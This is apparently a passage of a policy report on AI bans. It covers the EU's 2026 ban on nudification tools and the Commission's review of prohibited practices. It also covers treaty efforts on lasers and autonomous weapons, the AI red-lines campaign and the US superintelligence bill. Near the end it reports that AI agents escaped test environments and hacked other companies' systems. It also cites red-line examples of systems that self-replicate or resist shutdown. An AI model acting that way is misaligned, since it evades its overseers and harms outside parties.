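The omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added two points to Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. It has no exception for consent, but it allows for national defences, such as those for police work and *red-teaming*, which means trying to make a system produce harm to find its weaknesses.

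Consent under point (ba) must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and must cover the particular generation or manipulation. A woman who posts a photograph of herself has not agreed to a nude version of it. A company that sells a system intended for sexual images of real people should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. Seck and Maier warn that such checks carry privacy risks, especially for sex workers.

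The explanatory recitals narrow the ban further by excluding cartoons, medical images made with consent and edits that only change a picture's background. They also exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. Seck and Maier had warned in March that many of the Grok images that led to the ban, such as those of women in bikinis, might fall outside the proposed version, and under the final text they do.

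The ban applies to providers, who put an AI system on the market, and to deployers, who use one to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and the omnibus did not change that definition. A teenager who uses a nudification tool on a classmate's picture at home therefore seems to fall outside the ban, although criminal law may apply.

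A company whose general image generator can foreseeably make such images needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that it observes or hears about. Had the ban applied in January 2026, Grok would probably have failed this test for any images that exposed intimate parts, since a one-line request was enough and X tightened its restrictions only after the outcry. If somebody retrains a freely downloadable model on nude photographs, the original developer has a much better defence, because the ban does not hold significant technical modifications against the provider, and retraining is arguably one.

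The recitals also clarify that providers may keep developing the technical ability to generate images. The ban applies once they place a system on the market or put it into service.

### The argument over "reasonable and adequate"

No technical safeguard can stop every forbidden image, as Seck and Maier acknowledge, so a ban that covers general image generators has to tolerate some failures. They criticised the March drafts because nobody had specified how many failures were acceptable or which measures would be enough, so each provider could interpret "effective" in its own favour. They wanted companies to explain their safeguards in enough detail for independent experts to test the claims.

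Recital 12 of the final regulation partly answers them by listing suitable measures, including removing certain images from the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on complaints. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. They must also account for tricks ordinary users are likely to try.

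This lets an authority compare a company with its competitors. If their filters block an obvious request that the company's filter lets through, the company will struggle to argue that its filter is adequate. A standard tied to the state of the art can also rise as filters improve, unlike a fixed list of measures. But the recital leaves most of the original question about "sufficiently" open, because it sets no failure rate and does not require companies to publish the details that outside experts would need.

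The Commission is still preparing its answer. It published draft guidelines as the ban began to apply and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The uncertainty matters much less for a website that advertises undressing people in images, because its purpose already makes it illegal.

### Who enforces it

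*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online on the day the ban began to apply, and that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries. Their safeguards were impossible to verify. One day is too soon to judge the law, but these companies had had four months' notice.

National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of the ban (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The Commission enforces it for AI built into very large platforms, which should include Grok on X. Governments had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025 (European Commission, *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*). In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the AI Act, found the status of these designations clear in only 9 of the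 27 member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in 6. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court, but this is slow.

The Act's maximum fine is also less of a threat to small operators than it sounds. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that small and medium-sized companies face the lower of €35 million and 7 percent of turnover, not the higher. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000.

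An audit from October 2026 illustrates why small sites matter. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography. Those 50 cases cover several kinds of exposure. They found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women, while 22 members appeared on pages that paired their portrait or biography with a link to a nudification app. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover such pages, and they want duties placed on the app stores, payment companies and hosting firms that the tools rely on. Those firms are often easier for a European authority to reach than an anonymous website operator abroad.

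### Which step failed

The regulatory lag depends on which event one treats as the first warning.

| Starting event | Date | Time until the ban applied |
|---|---|---|
| First press reports of pornographic deepfakes | December 2017 | Nearly 9 years |
| DeepNude | June 2019 | 7 years 5 months |
| Deeptrace's count | October 2019 | 7 years 2 months |
| Almendralejo | September 2023 | 3 years 2 months |
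| Grok's editing feature | Late December 2025 | 11 months |
| Agreement on the ban | 7 May 2026 | Nearly 7 months |

The fairest starting point is DeepNude, the first widely reported product made for the purpose that the Union later banned. The ban came 89 months after DeepNude, and about 78 of those months had passed before Grok's users began using it to undress people in images. Legislators then needed a little over four months to agree on a text. Slow legislation therefore explains only a small part of the delay, although the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that legislation is much slower than innovation.

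By the end of June 2019, a developer had built a nudification tool and admitted that people would misuse it, so difficulty predicting the harm does not explain the delay. The objection that this is hindsight bias is weak, because the early warnings described harm that had already happened.

A lack of evidence is a better excuse for the delay, but only evidence about the scale of the problem was lacking. Good estimates of the number of victims came late. A UNICEF study across 11 countries, which Heinz and Batista Cabanas cite, found that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in 2025, but it appeared only in 2026. Some popular figures are still poor. For example, Euronews (2026) reported 705 million downloads of deepfake pornography apps, but downloads don't measure how many people used the apps to make fake nude images of somebody. Yet the Commission proposed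 a ban on subliminal manipulation in 2021 without naming anyone harmed by it, and by that standard there was already ample evidence on nudification in 2019.

The remaining explanation is political priority, though legislators did not simply ignore the problem. They treated deepfakes mainly as a content problem, at a time when much of the public debate was about elections. They required labels, made platforms remove illegal images, and in 2024 passed a directive that makes sharing sexual deepfakes a crime from 2027. These measures dealt with images and the people who spread them, but did not stop companies from selling the tools. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that policymakers had not necessarily underestimated AI. He instead blamed a lack of legal certainty, describing a perceived gap in the law. McNamara has an interest in defending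 colleagues, but the dates of the measures support the claim that they knew about the problem.

A ban on purpose-built tools would also have been easy to write in 2021. Such products have almost no legitimate use, so the Commission would not have needed to define adequate safeguards. That ban would have missed Grok, which has many other uses, but legislators had a warning about Grok too. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok produced images of women in underwear or swimwear when users replied to the women's photographs asking it to undress them. Six months later, the Commission proposed the omnibus without a ban.

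The Grok images made inaction harder to defend because they appeared publicly on a network that politicians and journalists use every day, and one well-known company was responsible. Parliament also happened to be considering an amending bill with a fixed deadline. Without that bill, the same outrage would probably have taken much longer to produce a ban, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation and it had shown little urgency in January.

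## How does the European Union look for the next practice to ban?

Legislators added the ban on nudification tools to Article 5 through a bill meant to simplify the AI Act, but the Act also has its own procedure for finding missing bans. Under Article 112(1), the European Commission must assess once a year whether the bans in Article 5 or the high-risk list in Annex III need to change, and send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. The first review came out more than nine months late, after legislators had already agreed to close the one clear gap it identified.

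### What the Act requires

Article 112, which the European Commission's *Article 112* reproduces in full, gives the Commission considerable freedom in how it looks for practices to ban. The Commission must take into account the views of the Parliament, the Council and the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives. National authorities must give it information when it asks. Its AI Office must develop an "objective and participative" method for judging risks. If the Act needs amending, the Commission must propose the change, taking account of new technology and AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. The article does not require harm to have occurred before the Commission proposes a change.

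The Commission's duty to check the bans every year lasts only as long as its power to amend the high-risk list by itself. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews unless the Parliament or the Council objects. An objection would also end the yearly check on the bans, even though the Commission never had the power to change the bans by itself.

### The conditions for a new ban

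The European Commission published its first report, COM(2026) 234, on 20 May 2026. It set at least two conditions for adding a ban, and a practice has to meet both:

- The practice is new or emerging, it undermines EU values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Article 5 does not already cover it.
- A gap in the law remains even after taking other EU legislation into account.

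The Commission also looks for "substantial evidence", and considers only practices that are especially harmful and abusive.

Some of the existing bans might have failed these tests. The ban on subliminal manipulation lacked substantial evidence, and a strict official could have argued that the fines on Clearview AI showed existing law already covered face scraping. The Commission does have some leeway when laws overlap, because it accepts that other laws approach a problem from different angles and may not deal with all of it.

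Both conditions are for adding bans. The Act has criteria for taking a use off the high-risk list, but the Commission set none for deciding that a ban is needless. The Commission can therefore find a missing ban more easily than a needless one in its review. It was under little pressure to look for needless bans, since most respondents to its consultation did not ask it to remove any.

### Asking governments and the public

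The Commission drew on three sources: member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

The European Union asked member states whether to change its list of banned AI practices at a meeting on 13 May 2025, just over three months after the first bans took effect. Most of those present saw no need to change the list, and nine governments confirmed this in writing. They said they had little data and no experience of enforcement, and would have more to contribute later. Only one government suggested a new ban, on AI for making malware.

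The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses. Of these, 150 came from companies, 93 from associations and 56 from civil society organisations. Universities, research institutes, think tanks and consumer organisations together sent 29, and 138 people responded as individuals. Just over 10 percent of respondents proposed additional bans.

The Commission reports that a significant number of respondents considered the list of banned practices sufficient, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as holding that view. The consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, so many companies probably had no reason to comment on bans. The figure for new bans is more informative because respondents had to write out their proposals, but it covers only those who chose to answer and doesn't show how widely Europeans share the concern.

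### Sorting 3,791 incidents

The Commission relied mainly on the OECD's news-based AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor for evidence of actual harm. It sorted all 3,791 incidents the monitor recorded between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025 into six groups. It gave only rough proportions because the monitor's summaries were often too short to classify a case precisely.

| Group | Approximate share | What the Commission did |
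|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Set aside |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles | 10 percent | Set aside |
| Covered by transparency rules, such as unlabelled deepfakes | Not given | Set aside |
| Hypothetical risks | Not given | Set aside |
| Possibly relevant to the bans in Article 5 | 20 percent | Examined |
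| Possibly relevant to the high-risk list | 10 percent | Examined |

The Commission therefore examined in more detail about 30 percent of the incidents, or roughly 1,100. By subtraction, unlabelled deepfakes and hypothetical risks together made up a little over a tenth of the total.

The largest group included privacy violations, copyright disputes and military uses of AI. Leaving out military AI makes sense, because the Act does not apply to it. Setting aside incidents that another law covers is harder to justify. If people keep suffering a harm that a law already forbids, that law may not be working, which is one of the things the Commission said it wanted to find out. Reports about Clearview would probably have gone into this group as a matter for data protection authorities.

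Some of the incidents that might concern Article 5 involved practices it already bans, such as emotion recognition at work, and some were too vague to judge. A considerable number were similarly harmful but not clearly covered. The Commission identified sexual deepfakes and AI-enabled scams as the two areas of concern from this last group.

### Leaving out hypothetical risks

The Commission defined a hypothetical risk as one that had caused no harm when the monitor recorded it. It further analysed only damage that had occurred or had been reasonably likely to occur, so it may have kept some near misses. But it excluded many of the cases the OECD would call hazards.

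Leaving hazards out is a reasonable way to weigh evidence, since news stories about what AI might do are often speculation and the Commission was using the monitor to learn which risks had materialised. But the Commission's first condition for a ban refers to "new or emerging" practices, and an emerging practice may not have hurt anyone yet. An incident analysis that excludes hazards can therefore support a reactive ban but rarely an anticipatory one.

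Suppose a company advertises an app that imitates dead relatives to sell things to the bereaved, and journalists write about it before anyone has used it. Under the Commission's method, those articles would count as reports of a hypothetical risk. Analysts would study the app only after it had harmed someone, or after a government or a respondent to the consultation had raised it.

Even then, the Commission would probably want evidence of incidents. It rejected some of the public's proposals partly because of the incident records. When it considered whether AI for independent learning should count as high-risk, it noted that it had found no incidents involving such systems. In 2021, by contrast, it had wanted the law to intervene wherever concern could reasonably be anticipated. No rule in Article 112 explains the change, so the Commission chose the higher standard itself.

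The Commission could have kept the hypothetical cases on a separate list and checked a year later which of them had happened. This would have taken little effort and shown how reliable such warnings are.

### What became of the proposals

The Commission rejected some ideas outright, including bans on using AI to manage migration, on voice clones in consumer apps and on AI-generated personas in political messaging. It flagged others for monitoring, but none of the ideas led it to recommend a new ban.

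Sexual deepfakes came closest to a new ban. Several respondents had raised them, and they also appeared in the incident data. The Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people could not apply, because a nudification tool does not manipulate its victims into harmful behaviour. But it noted only a "potential regulatory gap" that needed more analysis.

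**AI-enabled scams** may already fall under the same two bans, for instance when a criminal uses a deepfake to pose as somebody's relative. The bans apply only if the harm is significant and there is a plausible causal link between the AI system and the loss. The Commission wants to see how national authorities interpret "significant" financial harm. Waiting for this is sensible because a new ban would be redundant if they read the existing ones broadly. However, waiting could leave frauds that take a small sum from each of many people uncovered.

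Of the proposed bans it postponed, the Commission had the weakest grounds for postponing the one on **emotion recognition in migration**. Several respondents wanted this ban because Article 5 bans such systems only in workplaces and schools. The Commission replied that there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect migrants. No such evidence could have existed, because those rules had not started to apply. The omnibus has since delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, so a ban that depends on evidence of their failure will have to wait until at least 2028. The Commission could instead have asked whether the software can read emotions at all, since the recitals of the 2024 Act record legislators' serious concerns about its scientific basis.

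The one government proposal concerned AI systems intended to make or spread **malware** that could damage critical infrastructure, compromise databases or threaten fundamental rights. The Commission thought existing law seemed to cover these risks, and cited the EU's directive on attacks against information systems. That directive already makes it a crime to produce or sell hacking tools for use in such attacks, so the Commission's answer is fairly convincing for purpose-built malware generators. No comparable EU rule existed for the makers of nudification tools.

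A ban based on intention would also have missed general models such as Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that its developer did not design for crime. The Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reports that a year later, in May 2026, 30 members of the European Parliament warned that the EU was "ill-equipped" for such tools. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a later open letter whose signatories warned that the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities. They called on EU leaders to fully enforce the Act's existing rules for the most capable models, and wanted officials to be able to check developers' claims about their models. These demands concern duties on developers, so Article 5 may be the wrong place to deal with general models that can hack.

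**Therapy and companion chatbots** did not fit the Act's categories. One member state had asked whether self-help chatbots should count as high-risk, and many respondents raised similar concerns. A chatbot that treats a specific mental health condition is probably a medical device and has to meet stricter rules, but one sold for general wellbeing usually is not. Most of these chatbots fit none of the uses on the high-risk list. The Commission can add uses only within the list's eight existing areas, and it does not have to review the areas themselves until August 2028.

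The Commission said that Article 5 might cover the most harmful chatbots, and that it would collect more evidence on the rest "in the coming years". Smith (2026) argues in *The Commission reviewed its AI list* that this is the most revealing part of the report because such products have already caused documented deaths in Europe. It is hard to establish whether a chatbot caused a particular death, but the Belgian case of 2023 was public by the time of the review.

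### A different law for chatbots

On 17 September 2026, four months after the report, the European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, a bill to protect minors from risky digital services. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

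*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes Article 14 of the bill, which covers both AI companions and general chatbots if minors can use them. Providers would have to avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not use what a child had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are very small companies, keep monitoring them afterwards.

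Roeingh welcomes the attention to design, since a chatbot can make a child dependent through months of messages that each look harmless. But it is hard to say when ordinary attachment becomes dependency, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The limit on memory also involves a trade-off, because memory makes a companion feel like a friend but can help a chatbot respond properly to a child who mentioned suicide the night before.

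The bill would place conditions on a product that stays on the market, much like the American laws on companion chatbots, and it would not protect adults. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it. The bill shows that the Commission can act on a harm without first finding that it meets the conditions for Article 5, so counting only additions to the list of bans would understate how much the EU responds to warnings.

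### The review and the Grok episode

The review ran alongside the events that led to the ban on nudification tools.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | The review's incident data end |
| 18 July 2025 | The public consultation closes |
| August 2025 | The first review is due |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the omnibus with no new bans |
| Late December 2025 | X users begin undressing people in images with Grok |
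| 11 February 2026 | A Council document records French and Spanish proposals for a ban |
| 7 May 2026 | The Parliament and the Council agree on the ban |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission publishes the review |

The missed deadline attracted attention only after the Grok episode. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) mentioned it when reporting that 57 members of the European Parliament had asked for a ban in January. In March the Commission told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the Parliament, that Article 5 did not cover sexual deepfakes, and it now expected to finish the review in April (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). It gave other members the same legal answer that week, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). That answer was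 also the most important finding of the review, which was published two months later.

Governments also acted before the review came out. France and Spain made their proposals during the talks on the omnibus (Agence Europe, *France and Spain want to amend AI Act*). Germany and Slovakia also supported the ban, which then entered the Council's draft negotiating position (Agence Europe, *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*). Meanwhile, Virkkunen had told members of the Parliament that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, already gave some protection (Agence Europe, *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*). The review still presented the governments' 2025 view that the list needed no changes, although the Council had agreed to change the list thirteen days before the review came out.

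The omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), refers in its recitals to the duty to keep Article 5 under review. It then justifies the new bans by the widespread use of AI to make intimate images without consent, and does not rely on any finding from the Commission's report.

The review's evidence points to a failure after the Act was written, because the Commission had evidence of the gap before its reporting deadline. The incident data ended seven months before the Grok episode, and respondents had raised nude deepfakes by July 2025. If the Commission had reported on time, it would have been much harder to propose an omnibus in November that left the gap open. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* says the gap arose because the Act's framers did not anticipate how soon capable image generators would reach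 the public or how easily people could abuse them. That may be true of Grok's scale.

The Commission did not say when it reached its conclusion, so it may have recognised that those cases mattered only after Grok made them prominent. If so, it failed to analyse warnings it had already collected, and better forecasting would not have fixed that.

### Were the bans too new to evaluate?

The Commission's main defence is that it was too early to judge. The first bans had applied only since February 2025, and many national authorities were not yet in place. The Act's chapter on penalties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. It said that a more substantive evaluation would be possible once the bans had applied for at least a year and common problems had begun to emerge. The bans had applied for more than fifteen months when it published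 the report, but it had learned little from that period because enforcement had not begun.

This is a good reason not to rewrite the existing bans, because nobody can know whether the ban on manipulation deals with scams until an authority or a court has applied it to one. It is a much weaker reason not to add a ban on something Article 5 plainly leaves out. The Commission worked out from the text alone, without an enforcement record, that the Act did not cover nudification tools.

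The legislators also chose a yearly review knowing the rules would start in stages. The Commission notes in the report that the Act provides for monitoring and revision even before some rules apply. If a lack of enforcement justified postponing judgement, the first reviews would have had little purpose.

### The 2026 review

The Commission said its next assessment was due in 2026, but it does not appear to have published one by 5 December. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes a discussion on 18 November of how member states are addressing prohibited practices, but does not mention a second assessment. The Board expects to meet next in early March. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that on 16 November the AI Office asked the Forum, which represents companies and civil society among others, to discuss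 either AI companions or AI agents as possible subjects for advice.

For the second review, the Commission plans to coordinate monitoring with national authorities and pay particular attention to the areas it flagged in the first. By then, it will have only a few months of enforcement experience. It has also promised to watch for new technology and emerging risks more generally, but has not said whether it will again set aside risks that have not yet harmed anyone.

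## Has anyone managed to prohibit an AI capability in advance?

The European Commission left hypothetical risks out of its incident analysis, but some campaigns for bans are based on such risks. None of these campaigns has yet produced a binding ban on an AI capability that had caused no harm. Campaigners often cite a treaty about lasers as a precedent.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had used them on any significant scale. The ban became the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons governments consider excessively cruel or indiscriminate.

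Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. States may not transfer such weapons to anyone, but the protocol does not ban developing or keeping them. It also exempts blindness caused as a side effect of a legitimate military laser, such as one that measures distances, guides bombs or disables an enemy's optical equipment.

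Many of these permitted lasers can blind people. The negotiators banned a purpose rather than a capability, so the best-known precedent for a capability ban actually restricts how a technology is used.

Working laser weapons already existed by 1995. The US Army had developed a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle, officially for use against optical sights, and cancelled it the same month that governments agreed on the protocol. A Chinese state company had advertised a portable laser that could injure people's eyes. Doctors also knew what a strong laser does to a retina, so the harm was easy to forecast. The negotiators mainly had to judge whether armies would use the weapons.

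Agreement still took nine years after Sweden and Switzerland first proposed a ban in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts, who described what sudden permanent blindness does to a young soldier. The United States resisted a ban until September 1995. By then armies had to give up little, because they could keep the lasers they valued most. Blinding lasers were also likely to become cheap and portable, and the countries that developed them first would have had to protect their own soldiers and pilots from them.

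### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The same convention has been much less successful with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, and a year later the convention's members agreed to start discussing these weapons.

The talks moved slowly. In 2023, members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries agreed.

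The members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference, held about every five years. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Support for some kind of action is wider. The coalition also reports that 163 states supported a United Nations General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), but voting for such a resolution does not commit a government to a treaty.

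The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposal changed during the week.

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
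| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The 128 members agreed to spend the next two years working on the instrument. The conference's president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons international law can forbid and which it can only regulate, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The members did not decide whether the result would be legally binding.

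The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Both had an interest in their descriptions, since a Swiss ambassador chaired the talks and the coalition wants to keep up pressure for a treaty. The wording supports a modest version of the Swiss view, because in 2023 the experts were to formulate elements that an instrument might contain, and now they are to draft the instrument itself. But any member can still veto the draft or refuse to make it binding.

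### The case against a treaty

The main opponents were large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). They have an obvious interest in avoiding restrictions, but they have also given reasons for their opposition over the years.

American diplomats have argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons, because commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm whatever weapon they use. The diplomats also argue that autonomy could save civilians, because software may identify a target more accurately than a frightened soldier. They add that voluntary good practice can adapt faster than a treaty. Russia complained in 2017 that nobody could show a working example of these weapons, and doubted that states could sensibly ban such a broad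 class of systems in advance.

Campaigners reply that existing law does not specify how much control a person must keep over an attack. If a machine kills the wrong people, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible, because the commander did not choose the target and the programmer did not order the attack. The ICRC does not campaign for disarmament in general, but during the conference it urged states, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

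The argument about accuracy may be right for some systems. Warships already carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and few campaigners want to ban those. But it is a weaker argument against having any treaty at all, since states could permit defensive systems and still forbid machines that target people.

Russia's 2017 objection looks weaker now. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have developed drones that can finish an attack without it. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, told reporters in Geneva that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, including AI that helps to choose targets. A treaty adopted in 2028 would therefore be partly a response to technology already in use. Opponents first said it was too early to define the weapons, but working examples now exist and armies have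 begun to depend on them. This fits Collingridge's dilemma, except that the warnings came early and were fairly specific.

The consensus rule explains only part of the failure, because governments banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995. Negotiators could then separate a weapon that armies could do without from lasers they needed. Autonomy is harder to separate, because the same drone may wait for a person's approval in one attack and act alone in the next, and the difference may be one software setting. An inspector who examined the drone between attacks could learn what it could do, but not how its operators had used it.

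Løvold thinks supporters will now have to seek a treaty outside the CCW. States did this with landmines, banning them in 1997 through a treaty that the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the armies most likely to use them, but it could be stricter than anything the CCW will produce and might make the weapons less acceptable even among countries that stay out.

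### The call for red lines

In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 90 organisations have signed it, as have more than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

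The organisers do not endorse particular red lines, but they give examples of two types that roughly match use bans and capability bans. The uses include mass surveillance, making child sexual abuse material, and letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Their examples of what they call AI behaviours include systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them.

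Leaving the list open made it easier to collect signatures, since people who disagree about where to draw a line can still agree that there should be one. It also postponed settling that disagreement, which is the hardest part of the work. The organisers report that six areas of risk came up independently in each of their workshops, including help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. This agreement is a useful start, but the workshops all belonged to one campaign, and people who agree that a risk is serious may still want very different rules.

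On 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had no such agreement. The organisers' progress account lists workshops, meetings with diplomats from more than 20 countries and statements of support, but no commitments by states. Even the organisers' plan aimed for less than the demand. They hoped that the end of 2026 would bring either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. A treaty with inspectors and penalties would have come years later.

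The United States is also unlikely to join an international ban soon. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The organisers cite treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines and the ozone layer to show that red lines are possible. These treaties are good evidence that rival states can agree, but weaker evidence that they can do so before a harm occurs. Armies had used poison gas in the First World War and the United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan long before the relevant treaties. Landmines had injured civilians for decades before the treaty banning them, and scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer two years before the Montreal Protocol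 of 1987. The organisers' clearest example of agreement before a harm is the 2005 United Nations declaration on human cloning, which is not binding.

In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest thing to an international red line on AI. It came before any harm, but it restricts a use rather than a capability, has no means of enforcement, and probably didn't require either government to give up anything it wanted.

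### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most ambitious capability ban yet proposed in the United States. Two left-wing members of Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one. The first covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that somebody can easily modify to reach that level. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

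The bill would bar anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligence. Individuals who tried would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would lose the right to do business, a penalty the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Development of advanced AI would pause until the department had set safety rules, and companies would then need its approval before releasing an advanced system. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

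The harm that the bill addresses, humans losing control of their future to machines, has not occurred, so the ban would be anticipatory. But its sponsors presented it as a response to events. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that AI agents at OpenAI and other companies had escaped their test environments that summer and hacked other companies' systems, and that the bill "addresses these recent events". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, also reported that the bill followed "a rash of incidents".

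This is a common way to win support for an anticipatory ban, and it is partly reasonable. The escapes are evidence that developers cannot reliably control the systems they have, which makes it harder to trust them with stronger ones. But the escapes are much weaker evidence that a stronger system would try to overthrow a government. The ban on superintelligence would not have prevented them unless the agents already counted as superintelligent. The pause and the approval process address the problem the escapes exposed more directly.

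The bill is unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on far milder rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, told Roll Call that a more measured approach was necessary. A rival bill from one Democrat and one Republican would only have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports that Sanders was still urging the Senate to act after the November midterm elections, saying he would "rather be safe than sorry".

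Opponents think this approach to safety would give up too many benefits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2026), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and also hopes for medical breakthroughs. How much would be lost depends on how many useful systems the definition of superintelligence covers.

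### What would an inspector measure?

Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for building a nuclear weapon without permission. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, and experts broadly agree on what the result means, but no comparable measurement exists for superintelligence.

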